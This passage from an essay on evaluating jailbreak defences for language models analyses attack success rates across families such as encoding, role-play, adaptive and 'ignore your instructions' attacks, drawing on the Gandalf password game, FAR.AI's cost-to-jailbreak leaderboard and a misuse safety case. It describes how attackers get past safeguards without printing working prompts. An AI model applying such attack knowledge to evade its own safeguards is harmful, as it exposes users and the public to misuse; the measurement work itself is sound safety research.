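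The guarantee's other limit is that it covers only weighted averages, not the combined rate, which is the share of requests that at least one attack breaks. Suppose two attacks each break the same 30 of 100 requests on one system. On a second system, each attack breaks only 20 of those 100 requests, but the two sets don't overlap. The second system is safer against both attacks, and both systems faced identical tests, yet the second system's combined rate is 40%, compared with 30% for the first.

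### Where the proportions differ

A benchmark that sends every system the same fixed prompts gives them all the same mix of attacks. MLCommons ran the same requests and attacks on all eight models it tested, so differences in mix can't explain their ranking. A reversal becomes possible when a reader compares results from two benchmarks, or when attackers choose what to try.

Human red teams, the people whom developers hire to attack a model before release, can usually choose which attacks to try. A team will switch to something else if role-play fails, and may keep using role-play if it breaks the model in the first hour. Teams with different skills will also choose different attacks. If a developer publishes one success rate for last year's model and another for this year's, the mix of attacks may have changed along with the model.

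A bug bounty pays outsiders for attacks that work. Participants have little reason to report failed attacks, so the organiser may know the number of successes in each family but not the number of attempts. In that case, the organiser can't calculate a success rate, either overall or by family. The number of reports per family also depends on which attacks participants expect to earn money, so a family with few reports may be one the model is well defended against or one that few participants tried.

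In public arenas, which are often run as games or contests, anyone can attack a model. Players choose their own attacks, and only the most persistent may keep attacking a harder system. Sarkar and Bandyopadhyay prove that a reversal can appear, vanish and return indefinitely as observations accumulate, so an arena's live leaderboard could show a reversal in March but not in April.

Even a test with a fixed plan can end up with different proportions if testers stop at the first success. Suppose they try a static attack on each of 100 requests, half easy and half hard, and use an adaptive attack only if the static one fails.

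| | Easy requests | Hard requests | All requests tried |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static attack | 40 of 50 (80%) | 0 of 50 (0%) | 40 of 100 (40%) |
| Adaptive attack | 9 of 10 (90%) | 10 of 50 (20%) | 19 of 60 (31.7%) |

The adaptive attack does better on both easy and hard requests but has a lower overall success rate, because the static attack has already succeeded on most of the easy ones. The reversal here is between two attacks on one system. A developer who relied on the overall rates would focus on defending against the static attack instead of the more effective adaptive one.

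Dropping responses from the score can also reverse a comparison. Suppose Systems A and B from the first example each face 500 static and 500 adaptive attacks, and their success rates for each family stay the same among scored responses. A answers everything, and 16% of attacks on it succeed. B returns an empty reply to 400 of the static attacks, and the testers leave those out. B's score then combines 1 success in 100 static attacks with 100 in 500 adaptive ones, or 16.8%, so B looks slightly worse than A. Counting the empty replies as failed attacks would give B 10.1%. Real tests can produce this many empty replies, as Franco's test of Fable 5 did.

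### Correcting for the mix in the Gandalf data

Pfister, Volhejn and colleagues (2025) corrected for this kind of distortion in *Gandalf the Red*. They work at Lakera, an AI security company that runs Gandalf, a public game in which players try to get a language model to reveal a password. The game needs no judge to decide whether a player has won, because players must enter the correct password to move on.

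In October and early November 2024, the researchers ran the game as an experiment and collected about 279,000 prompts from some 15,000 players. Each player got one of three OpenAI models at random (GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini or GPT-4, all old by now) and one of three tasks. In the general task the model was an ordinary chatbot, in the summarising task it summarised the player's text, and in the topic task it was supposed to talk only about wizards. Players first faced a model with no defence, then one with a short defensive prompt. Those who got past both faced three more defences in random order: a filter for certain words, a second model that checked the exchange, and a long defensive prompt. The final level combined these defences.

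Random assignment made the groups of players comparable at the start, but they became less so as weaker players failed to advance. On the general task, 38% of attackers failed against GPT-4o-mini with the short prompt, compared with about 20% for the other two models. The players who reached the later levels on GPT-4o-mini had therefore overcome a harder obstacle and were probably better attackers. Pfister and colleagues warn that the models' security cannot be compared directly on those levels, and that only the security each defence adds to the short prompt is comparable.

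The researchers also assigned GPT-3.5 to 60% of new players until 23 October and to 25% after that. On the same day, the summarising task became more common and the general task less common. The summarising data should therefore contain a smaller share of GPT-3.5 sessions than the general data, so comparing the tasks without separating the models would partly measure differences between the models.

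The researchers trained a classifier to sort prompts into nine categories of attack, such as asking for a hint, asking for a story that contains the password, or telling the model to ignore its earlier instructions. They wanted to know which category worked best on each task, but had to adjust the raw success rates because players changed their methods from level to level and some levels were much harder than others. Without the adjustment, a category that players used mainly against weak defences would look more effective than it is.

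The study describes the problem with a causal graph, a diagram in which an arrow from one variable to another means that the first affects the second. The arrow from attack category to success represents the effect of interest. The defence (the level together with the model) and the task each have arrows to both attack category and success. This makes them confounders, variables that affect both the supposed cause and the outcome and so can make the two move together even when neither affects the other.

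With this graph, the researchers define the adjusted rate as the success rate that would result if attackers on a given task had to use a given category against a randomly chosen defence. The usual formula for such an adjustment, applied to category *a* and task *s*, is

adjusted rate(*a*, *s*) = Σ_d P(success | *a*, *d*, *s*) × P(*d* | *s*)

The adjusted rate is the average of a category's success rates against each defence, weighted by that defence's share of all attacks on the task, whatever their category. As an invented example, suppose two defences each receive half of all attacks. Players use one category 90 times against the weak defence, where it works 60% of the time, and 10 times against the strong one, where it works 10% of the time. The category's raw rate is 55%, and its adjusted rate is 35%.

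After the adjustment, telling the model to ignore its instructions had a success rate of about 0.5 on the summarising task and 0.2 on the general one. Pfister and colleagues list these figures in the opposite order, but they also state that the attack did better on summarising. They explain the difference by how the model treats the player's text. A summariser is supposed to treat the text as material, not instructions, so an attacker has to override that rule first. A general chatbot already follows what the user types, and the most successful categories there included indirect questions, requests for partial information and requests for fiction.

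This result is a good argument for reporting by setting as well as by family, but it is less secure as an estimate of how often the attack works. The analysis uses only the last prompt each player sent on each level, which is either the one that worked or the one after which the player gave up. On the general task with GPT-4, players who beat the long defensive prompt needed about 34 prompts on average, so the success rate per prompt would be far lower. The graph also leaves out player skill. If better players prefer certain categories, those categories will look more effective than they are, and adjusting for the defence will not fully remove that bias. Prompts also often combine several categories, so it is less clear what using one category would mean. The study reports adjusted rates and rates within each level, but no pooled raw rates, so readers can't see how much the adjustment changed.

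The Gandalf figures also contain something close to a reversal. The final level adds filtering to the long defensive prompt, so it should stop at least as many attacks as the prompt alone. Yet in six of the nine combinations of model and task, a smaller share of attackers failed on the final level than against the prompt alone. For GPT-4 on the general task, the shares were 78% and 93%. This is probably because only players who had beaten every earlier defence could reach the final level.

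This evidence is weak, because few players got that far and some of the gaps may be due to chance. The study also reports that between 2.9% and 6.4% of the players who got that far beat the final level, depending on the task, which would make it clearly the hardest. Those percentages seem to count everyone who had cleared the earlier levels, including people who never attacked the final one.

Franco's comparison of Opus 4.8 and Fable 5.1 shows how a difference in attack mix could exaggerate a gap between two systems. Franco avoided this by pooling only the attack families that both models faced, which gave rates of 5.8% for Opus 4.8 and 8.2% for Fable 5.1. Adding the fixed obfuscation attacks, which only Opus 4.8 faced, would have lowered its rate to about 1.6%, making Fable 5.1's rate about five times as high.

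No published jailbreak results yet seem to document a full reversal, in which one system does better in aggregate but the other does better in every family. The concern therefore rests on the arithmetic and on near cases like these two. However, a reversal would be hard to notice because few publications give the number of attempts per family for each system.

### When the breakdown misleads

So far the breakdown has been a better guide than the aggregate rate, because the difference in the mix of attacks came from the testers and was unrelated to the systems' safety. But a defence can also change the mix. For example, if a company adds a filter that stops most encoding attacks, attackers may switch to adaptive ones.

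| | Encoding attacks | Adaptive attacks | All attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the filter | 80 of 800 (10%) | 60 of 200 (30%) | 140 of 1,000 (14%) |
| After the filter | 2 of 200 (1%) | 200 of 800 (25%) | 202 of 1,000 (20.2%) |

The success rate fell in both families, but the company now has 62 more successful attacks than before. If the switch was a response to the filter, those extra attacks are a consequence of installing it. This case has the same form as the example of Systems A and B, so someone who had learned always to trust the breakdown would overlook the increase and call the filter a success.

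The two examples differ in what caused the mix of attack families. Under a rule from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, an analysis can adjust for a confounder but not for anything the supposed cause affects. In the first example, the testers' choices determined the mix, so attack family acts as a confounder and the comparison should hold it fixed. In the second, the filter changed the mix, which changed the success rate. Attack family is therefore a mediator, a variable on the path from cause to outcome, and holding it fixed removes part of the filter's effect.

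The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates mediators with the effect of birth control pills on thrombosis, a blood-clotting condition. The pill raises the risk of thrombosis through a chemical in the blood, but it also lowers the risk by preventing pregnancy, which is a cause of thrombosis. Comparing pill users with non-users separately among pregnant and non-pregnant women would leave out this protective effect. A woman who wants to know whether taking the pill will raise her overall risk needs the combined figures, as long as users and non-users don't differ in other ways.

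In *Lord's Paradox Revisited*, Pearl applies the distinction to a dispute between two imaginary statisticians over whether sex affects weight gain. One compares the average gain of boys and girls, and the other compares boys and girls with the same initial weight. Sex affects initial weight, which in turn affects weight gain. Pearl concludes that both calculations are correct, because the first estimates the total effect of sex and the second estimates its direct effect, which excludes the part that runs through initial weight.

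The rise in the aggregate attack success rate from 14% to 20.2% estimates the filter's total effect, including how attackers responded to it. A company deciding whether to keep the filter as it is needs this estimate. However, the comparison is fair only if nothing else changed in the meantime, and attackers' habits also shift for reasons unrelated to any one defence.

The family rates estimate the direct effect, which is how much the filter helps against a fixed set of attacks. The filter would have cut the overall rate from 14% to 5.8% with the original mix of attacks, and from 26% to 20.2% with the new mix. An engineer who wants to know whether the filter works as designed, or which family to work on next, should look at these figures. They also show that the company shouldn't simply remove the filter, since attackers who have learned adaptive attacks might keep using them and succeed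 26% of the time.

Neither figure accounts for the number of attacks. Adaptive attacks usually take more effort than ready-made encodings, so some attackers may give up instead of switching. If the total fell from 1,000 attacks to 500 with the same new mix, the success rate would still be 20.2%, but the number of successes would drop from 140 to 101. A company that cares about harm needs the number of successes as well as the rates.

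Under Pearl's version of a common intuition, a measure that helps in every group must help overall, provided that it does not change how people are distributed among the groups. The filter breaks that condition. Readers can't tell from the numbers alone whether the condition holds, because the same table could come from testers who chose different attacks or from attackers who responded to a defence. If System B faced 900 adaptive attacks because its attackers had tried static ones and given up on them, part of the mix would be an effect of B's own defences, and its comparison with System A would need to be re-examined. A report that gives success rates by family should therefore also state who chose the attacks and whether they could change their choice after seeing the results.

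Sarkar and Bandyopadhyay dispute Pearl's view that the paradox can only be understood through causes, and argue that much of it follows from the arithmetic of ratios. They also point out that either the combined or the divided table can be the right one for the same data in the same context, depending on the question. The disagreement matters little in practice for jailbreak results, because total and direct effects are already answers to two separate questions about the same data.

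The direct effect is also harder to estimate than it appears from the table, because when the mix of attacks changes, the people using each kind of attack may also change. In the filter example, the fall in the success rate for adaptive attacks from 30% to 25% could have happened even if the filter did nothing against them. Suppose the original 200 adaptive attacks came from skilled people who still succeed 30% of the time, and the 600 new ones came from less skilled people who succeed 23.3% of the time. The combined success rate would be 25%, and the fall would be due entirely to the newcomers.

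The same problem can make a safer system look worse in one row of a family table. For example, two new systems could face the earlier test of 50 easy and 50 hard requests, in which an adaptive attack follows only if a static one fails. On the weaker system, the static attack breaks all 50 easy requests, and the adaptive attack then breaks 10 of the 50 hard ones, or 20%. On the stronger system, the static attack breaks nothing, so the adaptive attack is tried on all 100 requests and breaks 35 of them (30 easy and 5 hard), or 35%.

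A table by attack family would show the stronger system doing worse against adaptive attacks, even though the adaptive attack broke only 10% of the hard requests on that system and 20% on the weaker one. Counting the requests broken by either attack ranks the systems correctly, with 35% broken on the stronger system and 60% on the weaker one. Running every attack on every request, even after one succeeds, would prevent the reversal.

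Choosing the families after seeing the results is a last danger. *The Inverse Simpson Paradox (How To Win Without Overtly Cheating)* (2008) examines whether someone can divide two series of successes and failures so that each part reverses the overall conclusion. In its simplest example, splitting university admissions by department removes a gap instead of reversing it. A division admits 41 of 100 men and 29 of 100 women. If one department admits 20% of each sex and the other admits 50%, the whole gap comes from which department people applied to.

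A developer whose system had the worse aggregate rate could likewise search for attack families that make the system look equal or better in every row. Any building block in FAR.AI's catalogue could be used to divide the attacks, so there would be many ways to do it. Fixing the families before the test prevents most of this searching. MLCommons, for example, published its categories months before its results.

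## Choosing weights for a single figure

Anyone who turns a table of attack families into one number has to decide how much each family counts. Suppose testers run encoding, role-play and adaptive attacks on two systems and get these attack success rates:

| Attack family | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Encoding | 1% | 12% |
| Role-play | 10% | 15% |
| Adaptive | 40% | 20% |

If every family counts equally, A averages 17.0% and B 15.7%, so B looks slightly safer. If encoding counts for 70%, role-play for 25% and adaptive attacks for 5%, A averages 5.2% and B 13.2%, so A looks much safer.

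### When the weights matter

Call the three weights w_e, w_r and w_a, and let them add up to 1. A has the lower average whenever

11 w_e + 5 w_r > 20 w_a

The numbers are the gaps between the two systems in each row of the table. A ranks higher if adaptive attacks have less than 20% of the weight, and B ranks higher if they have more than about 35.5%, however the rest is divided. The split between encoding and role-play affects the ranking only between those values. So two people who disagree about the exact weights may still agree on the ranking.

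When one system has the lower rate in every family, as Claude Fable 5 did against Claude Opus 4.8 in Franco's tests, no set of weights applied to both systems can change the ranking. But if each system is better in at least one family, someone can put either of them first by giving enough weight to a family where it does better. Whether one system has the lower rate in every family also depends on how finely the testers divide the attacks. A system that does better against encoding attacks in general may do worse against one particular code, which would show up if the testers split that family.

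A weighted average always lies between the lowest and highest family rates, so the spread of those rates also limits how far the weights can move a system's score. B's score can only fall between 12% and 20%, but A's could be anything from 1% to 40%.

### Direct standardisation

Epidemiologists have a similar problem when they compare death rates. Suppose a retirement town has 2 deaths a year per 1,000 people under 65 and 40 per 1,000 people aged 65 or over, while a university town has 3 and 50. The retirement town has the lower death rate in both age groups, but 40% of its residents are 65 or over, compared with 10% in the university town. The retirement town's overall death rate is therefore 17.2 per 1,000, compared with 7.7 in the university town.

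In direct standardisation, epidemiologists calculate the death rate for each age group in each town, choose a standard population with fixed shares of each age group, and average each town's rates using those shares. If 20% of the standard population is over 65, the standardised rates are 9.6 for the retirement town and 12.4 for the university town. The same calculation for attacks is

standardised rate = Σ W_f × p_f

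where p_f is a system's success rate for family f and W_f is that family's share in a declared standard mix. The testers don't have to run attacks in the standard proportions. They could run 300 attacks from each family, which gives them enough data on the rarer ones, and apply weights of 70%, 25% and 5% afterwards.

A standardised rate describes an imaginary population, so A's 5.2% is mainly useful for comparison with another system's rate under the same weights. The choice of standard can still decide the ranking when neither side has the lower rate in every group, for example when one town has lower death rates among the young and the other among the old. Standards also go out of date. American statisticians replaced the 1940 population with the 2000 population as their standard for deaths from 1999 onwards, and had to recalculate earlier rates to keep the trend comparable. Benchmark maintainers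 who revised their weights could recalculate earlier results only if they had kept the success rate for each attack family.

It is also harder to standardise by attack family than by age, because testers define families differently and attackers can switch between them.

### Where the weights could come from

A pooled score weights each family by its number of prompts, often by default. Pooling all attempts would give the most precise estimate of the success rate if every family had the same true rate, but families differ a great deal. A team that generates 600 encoding prompts with a script, collects 300 role-play prompts and builds 100 adaptive attacks would report 7.6% for A and 13.7% for B, mostly because encoding is easy to automate.

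A tester can instead fix the weights when designing the test. In the MLCommons benchmark, Maple and colleagues applied every attack to the same requests, so each of the 11 scored attacks has about one eleventh of the weight. This limits how much one unfair attack can change the average. After testing, they found that one attack had used the model Qwen2.5-7B to write its prompts, although a version of the same model was among the systems under test. If R is that system's average over 11 attacks and r is its rate for the suspect attack, dropping the attack lowers the average by (r − R)/10. If the average is 30%, it can fall by at most 7 percentage points. A category with two attacks still counts twice as much as a category with one, so weighting attacks equally doesn't always weight categories equally.

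Equal weight per family is less neutral than it seems, because the average depends on how many families the testers recognise. Suppose they divide encoding into three families and each system's success rate is the same in all three. With five rows instead of three, the equal-weight averages become 10.6% for A and 14.2% for B. A now ranks ahead of B, although neither system has changed. Testers can prevent this by making new subfamilies share the weight of the original family. Each kind of encoding would then count for one ninth, and the averages would return to 17.0% and 15.7%. The averages would still depend on which main families the testers choose.

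Weighting attack families by their frequency in real use gives a more practical figure, an estimate of how often the attacks people actually send succeed. The 70%, 25% and 5% weights could represent such a mix. But usually only the developer has the logs, and they may miss attacks that the developer's detectors don't recognise, which probably include some of the most successful. Substitutes for real traffic can also be misleading. In the jailbreak challenge behind *Guarding the Guardrails*, impersonation and fiction appeared in 51% of the dialogues, but contest participants may prefer different attacks from ordinary users. The choice of weights would have had a limited effect on the overall rate in that data, since success rates ranged only from 9.4% for encoding to 17.2% for data poisoning.

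Frequency weights also count a curious teenager's success the same as a determined poisoner's. Severity weights are meant to correct this by counting each success in proportion to the harm it could do. Suppose attacks arrive in the 70/25/5 mix, a successful encoding or role-play attack does one unit of harm on average, and a successful adaptive attack does 20 because persistent attackers ask for worse things. Then 100 attacks cause an expected 43.2 units of harm on A and 32.2 on B. B is safer by this measure whenever a successful adaptive attack does more than about nine times the harm of the others.

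Attack families are hard to weight by severity because severity depends on the request. The same role-play can be used to request an insult or a nerve agent, so testers would need to weight the requests and then measure which attacks succeed on them. MLCommons uses the same number of requests for each hazard, which gives defamation as much weight as indiscriminate weapons. Any other weighting would require someone to decide how many defamatory articles are as bad as one set of weapons instructions.

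The attacker's cost also matters, since more people can afford a cheap attack. If each attempt from family f costs c_f and succeeds independently with probability p_f, the expected cost of one success is c_f / p_f. Suppose an encoding attempt costs 1 cent, a role-play attempt 5 cents and an adaptive attempt $5. The cheapest way to succeed on A is role-play, at 50 cents, and on B it is encoding, at about 8 cents. A therefore looks safer, even though adaptive attacks succeed on it 40% of the time. But these costs can collapse when an attack becomes public. One person may spend weeks developing it, and thousands of others can then copy it for nothing.

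### How often the ranking changes in practice

Research on ordinary AI benchmarks gives some idea of how often the choice of tasks and weights matters. *The Benchmark Lottery* (2021) took the scores of 55 models on the eight language tasks of the SuperGLUE benchmark and recalculated the ranking for every possible set of four tasks. The 70 sets produced six different winners, and almost 60 of them gave different orders for the top three or top five models.

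In *BenchScope*, Sha and Zhao (2026) found a similar problem in the Open LLM Leaderboard, which averaged six benchmarks. When they drew the weights at random, the top model changed 38% of the time. The model that led under equal weights ranked 441st of 4,576 on the mathematics benchmark. Two of the six benchmarks ranked models almost identically, with a correlation of 0.96, so averaging all six effectively counted the same thing twice.

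Their measure of this overlap, effective dimensionality, could help with the problem of split families. It breaks the differences between models into independent components and takes each component's share of the total variation, λ_i:

effective dimensionality = 1 / Σ λ_i²

The effective dimensionality is 1 if one component explains all the variation, and 6 if six components explain equal shares. On the leaderboard, one component accounted for 75.6% of the variation and the effective dimensionality was 1.7. A low figure for attacks would suggest that the table had many rows but few independent measurements. The calculation would need results for far more systems than the eight MLCommons tested. Two families' success rates can also be correlated among today's systems but diverge later, when a developer trains against only one of them.

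A report could also replace the average with another rule. *What are the best systems?* (2022) compared averaging with another method of combining task results and found that the two agreed on the best and worst systems but not on the order in between. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) examined how much a developer would gain by training on the benchmark's own tasks and found that the arithmetic mean was among the easiest rules to manipulate. In the example, A's developer could train on the test's role-play prompts and cut A's rate on them from 10% to 5%, which would lower A's equal-weight average to 15.3%, just below B's.

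A win rate, which counts how often a system beats its competitors on each task, is harder to manipulate because a developer has to overtake them on many tasks. A already beats B in two of the three families, so it wins on this measure with or without the extra training. But the win rate ignores the size of each gap, and with more systems it depends on which competitors are included. Settling each pair by majority avoids that dependence but can produce a cycle, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. No cycle affected first place in either benchmark suite studied in the paper.

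On other benchmarks, changing the weights barely changes the ranking. *FinTrace* (2026), which tests how models use financial tools, ranks 13 models by the average of nine metrics. It dropped each metric in turn and compared the new ranking with the original using Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and falls with each pair of models that changes order. The lowest value was 0.974, which means that one of the 78 pairs had swapped. *BankerToolBench* (2026), a test of investment banking tasks, changed the weights of its grading criteria, and no model moved more than one place. Reweighting whole categories of criteria swapped only the third and fourth models, which had originally scored 53.6% and 53.2%.

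Weights affect a ranking most when systems have similar scores or different strengths. Systems could easily differ in which attacks they resist, because developers can train against particular attacks, so results should come with a check of how much the ranking depends on the weights. A tester could recalculate the ranking with each attack family left out, and with several plausible sets of weights, and report which systems change places.

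### If the attacker chooses

An average over families assumes that attackers use the families in fixed proportions, but an attacker who wants an answer will use whatever works. This suggests judging a system by the family that succeeds most often against it, which gives 40% for A and 20% for B. The other option is the any-attack rate, which is Union Coverage calculated across families instead of across the settings of one attack.

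The argument comes from earlier work on image classifiers, which can misread a picture after small changes that a person would hardly notice. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, studied classifiers facing several kinds of change, including slight noise across the whole image, larger changes concentrated in fewer pixels, and small rotations and shifts. Write R_i for the share of images that a classifier gets wrong when the attacker may use any change of kind i. They defined two summaries:

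- average error, which is (1/n) Σ R_i over the n kinds of change;
- worst-case error, the share of images that the classifier gets wrong when the attacker may pick the most damaging kind for each image.

They considered worst-case error the more natural measure for security, and their results show why. They trained a classifier of handwritten digits only against rotations and shifts, and it was 94.6% accurate against those but 0% accurate against noise. Its average accuracy was 47.3%, but an attacker who could choose the type of attack would fool it every time.

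They also trained classifiers to do well on one summary or the other. On photographs altered by noise and rotations, the classifier trained on all the changes had slightly higher average accuracy (73.0% against 72.4%), while the one trained on the worst change for each image had slightly higher worst-case accuracy (65.7% against 65.2%). These differences are too small to show much on 1,000 test images, but a developer who optimises for the published summary could end up with a different system.

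For language models, a table of family rates isn't enough to calculate the any-attack rate. That rate is at least the worst family rate and at most the sum of all the family rates, which gives 40% to 51% for A and 20% to 47% for B. If the attacks succeed independently of each other, the rates are 46.5% for A and 40.2% for B. If every request that breaks A does so under adaptive attacks, and no request breaks B under more than one attack family, the rates are 40% for A and 47% for B. A would then have the lower any-attack rate even though B has the lower worst family rate. Testers need to record which requests succeeded under each attack to determine the actual any-attack rate.

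Even the any-attack rate can understate what an attacker could do, because it covers only the attacks on the list, and attackers can combine methods. When Tramèr and Boneh mixed noise with rotation in the same image, the digit classifier's accuracy fell to 62.6%, from a worst case of 83.8% against the separate attacks. Mixing two kinds of noise had much less effect on a photograph classifier, lowering its accuracy from 61.1% to 58.0%. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) similarly found that training against separate attacks did not always minimise worst-case error, and introduced a single attack that draws on all the kinds of change at once.

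The opposite objection is that real attackers are weaker than the worst case assumes. In a study of the gap between machine learning security researchers and practitioners, Apruzzese and co-authors argued that "real attackers don't compute gradients", meaning that they don't use the mathematical optimisation common in research attacks. According to *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023), Apruzzese and co-authors could not identify a real attacker who had done so. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) adds that outsiders can't see inside network intrusion detection software or query it freely, so simple blind changes are more practical against it.

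This evidence carries over only partly to chatbots. Their model weights are often secret too, but anyone can send them messages and revise an attack after each reply, or download a tool that does the revising. The objection is stronger for attackers with little time or skill. Someone who can use only ready-made encoding and role-play prompts will succeed at most 10% of the time against A and 15% against B, so A is safer against that person, while B is safer against someone who can run adaptive attacks. A report that gives a worst case should therefore state which attacker it assumes and take the maximum over only the families that this attacker has the means to use.

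Taking a maximum also exaggerates chance differences. If 20 families all have a true success rate of 10% and testers run 50 attempts in each, the highest observed rate will average about 18.5%. Testing more families raises this average, so a system can look worse because its testers were more thorough. Retesting the worst family would correct this if only the new attempts count towards its rate.

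### Averaging the worst tenth

A compromise is to average over only the most successful attacks. OpenAI's o1 system card (2024) reports goodness@0.1 on StrongReject, an academic benchmark of known jailbreaks. This score measures the model's safety against the most effective 10% of jailbreak techniques for each prompt.

If a benchmark has 30 techniques, the calculation keeps the three that worked best on each request and averages the safety of the three responses. These techniques can differ between requests, as they would for an attacker who tried every technique. Replacing 10% with 100% would give the ordinary average, and keeping only the best technique would give the any-attack rate if each response is scored as either safe or unsafe. The percentage sets how much weight the most successful attacks get, and using 10% keeps one freak success from deciding the result for a request.

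Weak attacks can still dilute the score. Suppose three of 30 techniques break a request completely, so its goodness@0.1 is 0. If the testers add 30 techniques that never work, the most effective 10% grows to six techniques, three of which fail, and the score rises to 0.5 even though the model is just as vulnerable. Selecting the techniques after seeing the responses also favours judge errors, because a harmless reply that the judge marked as harmful will be among the worst.

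A developer can also change the rule between models. OpenAI's system card for o3 and o4-mini describes its jailbreak scores, including StrongReject, as the rate of outputs that are not unsafe. That description doesn't specify whether the top-10% rule still applies, which a reader needs to know before comparing the two cards.

### The cost of finding a jailbreak

FAR.AI summarises each system by the money an attacker would need to find a universal jailbreak, which is easier to interpret than a success rate. Timm and colleagues first tried each of their 1,000 random variants on eight requests per domain. Variants that worked on at least half went on to 24 new requests, and those that again worked on at least half went on to the full set of 72. They counted a variant as universal if it worked on at least 75% of the full set.

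The headline costs, $58 per universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, are the money spent on each model in July 2026 divided by the number of universal jailbreaks found, which was 63 for Grok and 18 for Gemini. Total spending was therefore about $3,700 on Grok and $5,000 on Gemini, so most of the gap in cost per jailbreak comes from the number found.

An attacker needs only one jailbreak, however, and 63 small variations on a single idea are harder to find than 63 unrelated ones, because they all lie in the same small part of the search space. Timm and colleagues therefore also modelled an attacker who tests variants one at a time and stops at the first reliable one:

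cost = price per attempt × attempts per variant × variants tried × redundancy

The attacker tries each variant on eight requests and continues with the promising ones up to 103 attempts each, which is enough to be fairly confident that a variant is universal. If 10% of variants pass the first screen, the average is 8 + 0.1 × 95 = 17.5 attempts per variant. The redundancy factor is 1 if the successful variants share no building blocks other than those every variant uses, and it rises as they overlap. This factor addresses the same problem as the split encoding family, since it keeps near-copies from counting as separate weaknesses.

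| Model | Average spend per jailbreak found | Modelled attacker, by domain | Same attacker without the screen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $58 | $102–206 | $719–954 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $278 | $307–581 | $1,900–6,200 |
| Claude Fable 5 | none found | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none found | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |

The ranges for Grok and Gemini exclude biology, where the random search found no universal jailbreak on either model and the estimate is again over $14,200. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), is therefore slightly wrong to present $58 as the price of an attack that works in every domain on Grok. The figure is for an attack that is universal in at least one domain.

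The figure for the two strongest models is a lower bound, not an estimate. If a share q of all variants were universal, the chance of finding none among 1,000 random ones would be about e^(−1000q), which drops to 5% when q is 0.3%. Finding none therefore rules out a share above 0.3% with 95% confidence, and FAR.AI converts that limit into dollars. Testing 10,000 variants without success would raise the bound about tenfold, even if the safeguards stayed the same. The bound also can't show which of the two models is safer.

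To claim that costs vary more than a hundredfold, FAR.AI compares this bound with the average spend of $58, which comes from a different calculation. If both figures are calculated with the modelled attacker, the bound is still between about 70 and 140 times the cost for Grok, depending on the domain. The models also stayed in the same order under every change the researchers made to the attacker's strategy and the definition of a universal jailbreak, although the dollar amounts changed several-fold.

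The order of the domains is less stable. The announcement lists cyberattacks as Grok's weakest domain, at $24 per jailbreak found. For the modelled attacker, however, cyber is the most expensive of the four domains in which the search succeeded, at $206. The cyber jailbreaks may have been more alike, or closer to the 75% threshold and so harder to confirm. A developer deciding which domain to fix first would put cyber first based on the announcement's cost, but last among these four based on the modelled attacker's cost.

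Measuring cost still requires choosing weights, because the cost depends on which variants the attacker samples. FAR.AI sampled evenly across core strategies, which in effect weights them equally. The experienced tester's variants, described earlier, succeeded far more often, so an expert who already knew what works would probably need fewer attempts. The search also left out attacks that are revised in response to the target, which Timm and colleagues expect to be especially useful against strong defences. The costs assume FAR.AI's own tools and exclude the attacker's labour, so they are better for comparing models than for estimating what an attacker would spend.

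FAR.AI also applies the worst-case argument to the choice of model. If one model refuses an attacker's request, the attacker can try another, so FAR.AI argues in its announcement that public safety depends on the weakest capable model within reach. On this view, a small improvement to Grok could do more for public safety than a large one to Fable 5, but an average over models would not show this.

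### From red-team effort to expected harm

The most ambitious alternative replaces the success rate with an estimate of harm. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes how a hypothetical developer could do this. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system's risk is below a stated limit. The paper's example concerns novices with less than $30,000 who spend over two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm.

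The developer gives a red team a representative set of harmful requests, lets its members use any attack they like, and records how long each member takes to get useful answers. The developer estimates the delay caused by account bans in a separate test, then combines the results to get E(r), the time an attacker needs to get past the safeguards for r requests.

Experts then estimate how a novice's chance of success grows with time spent, first for an assistant without safeguards. If a novice would make Q requests a day with that assistant, r requests take r/Q days. With safeguards the same progress takes r/Q + E(r) days, so

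p_with(r/Q + E(r)) = p_without(r/Q)

where p is the probability of causing the harm after a given time. The expected harm per year is

a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here a is the number of attempts per year, D is the damage from a successful one, and f(t) describes how long people are willing to keep trying. The developer subtracts the harm expected if the assistant didn't exist, and the remainder is the risk the assistant adds.

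For example, suppose a novice needs answers to 40 requests, makes two a day, and has a 10% chance of success once they have the answers. This takes 20 days without safeguards, or 50 if getting past the safeguards adds 30 days. With ten attempts a year, and with 30% of novices willing to spend 20 days but only 5% willing to spend 50, the safeguards reduce expected successes from 0.3 a year to 0.05.

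This approach covers most of the considerations behind the different weights. The number of attempts accounts for frequency, the damage for severity, and the time people will spend for the attacker's limits. The red team chooses its own attacks, so nobody has to assign weights to families such as encoding or role-play, and each family counts to the extent that it saves the attacker time.

This approach needs inputs that are much harder to measure than a success rate. Clymer and colleagues call theirs "a toy model with highly uncertain parameters", and several of the parameters come from expert surveys. They also assume that safeguards only delay attackers, that attempts are independent and that the number of attempts stays fixed. Choosing every value cautiously would protect against underestimating the risk, but Clymer and colleagues warn that too much caution could produce false alarms and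 burden developers unnecessarily.

A published universal jailbreak could also make the estimate obsolete, because it would reduce the evasion time for everyone. In a simulation with example values, the risk passed the limit three months after such a jailbreak appeared, which left time for the developer's planned one-month response. The same plan could fail for a harm that takes only a few days to carry out. The red team therefore has to keep testing after release, including with attacks it finds online or buys.

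These features make the method better suited to a developer's own decisions than to a public ranking. Two developers could enter the same red-team results into the model and get very different risks because they estimated attempts or damage differently. Each calculation also covers only one route to harm, such as writing a particular kind of malware. A single figure for the whole system would have to add the routes together, and if one is measured in deaths and another in financial losses, someone must again decide how much each counts.

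## Dating attacks: what the vintage of an attack tells

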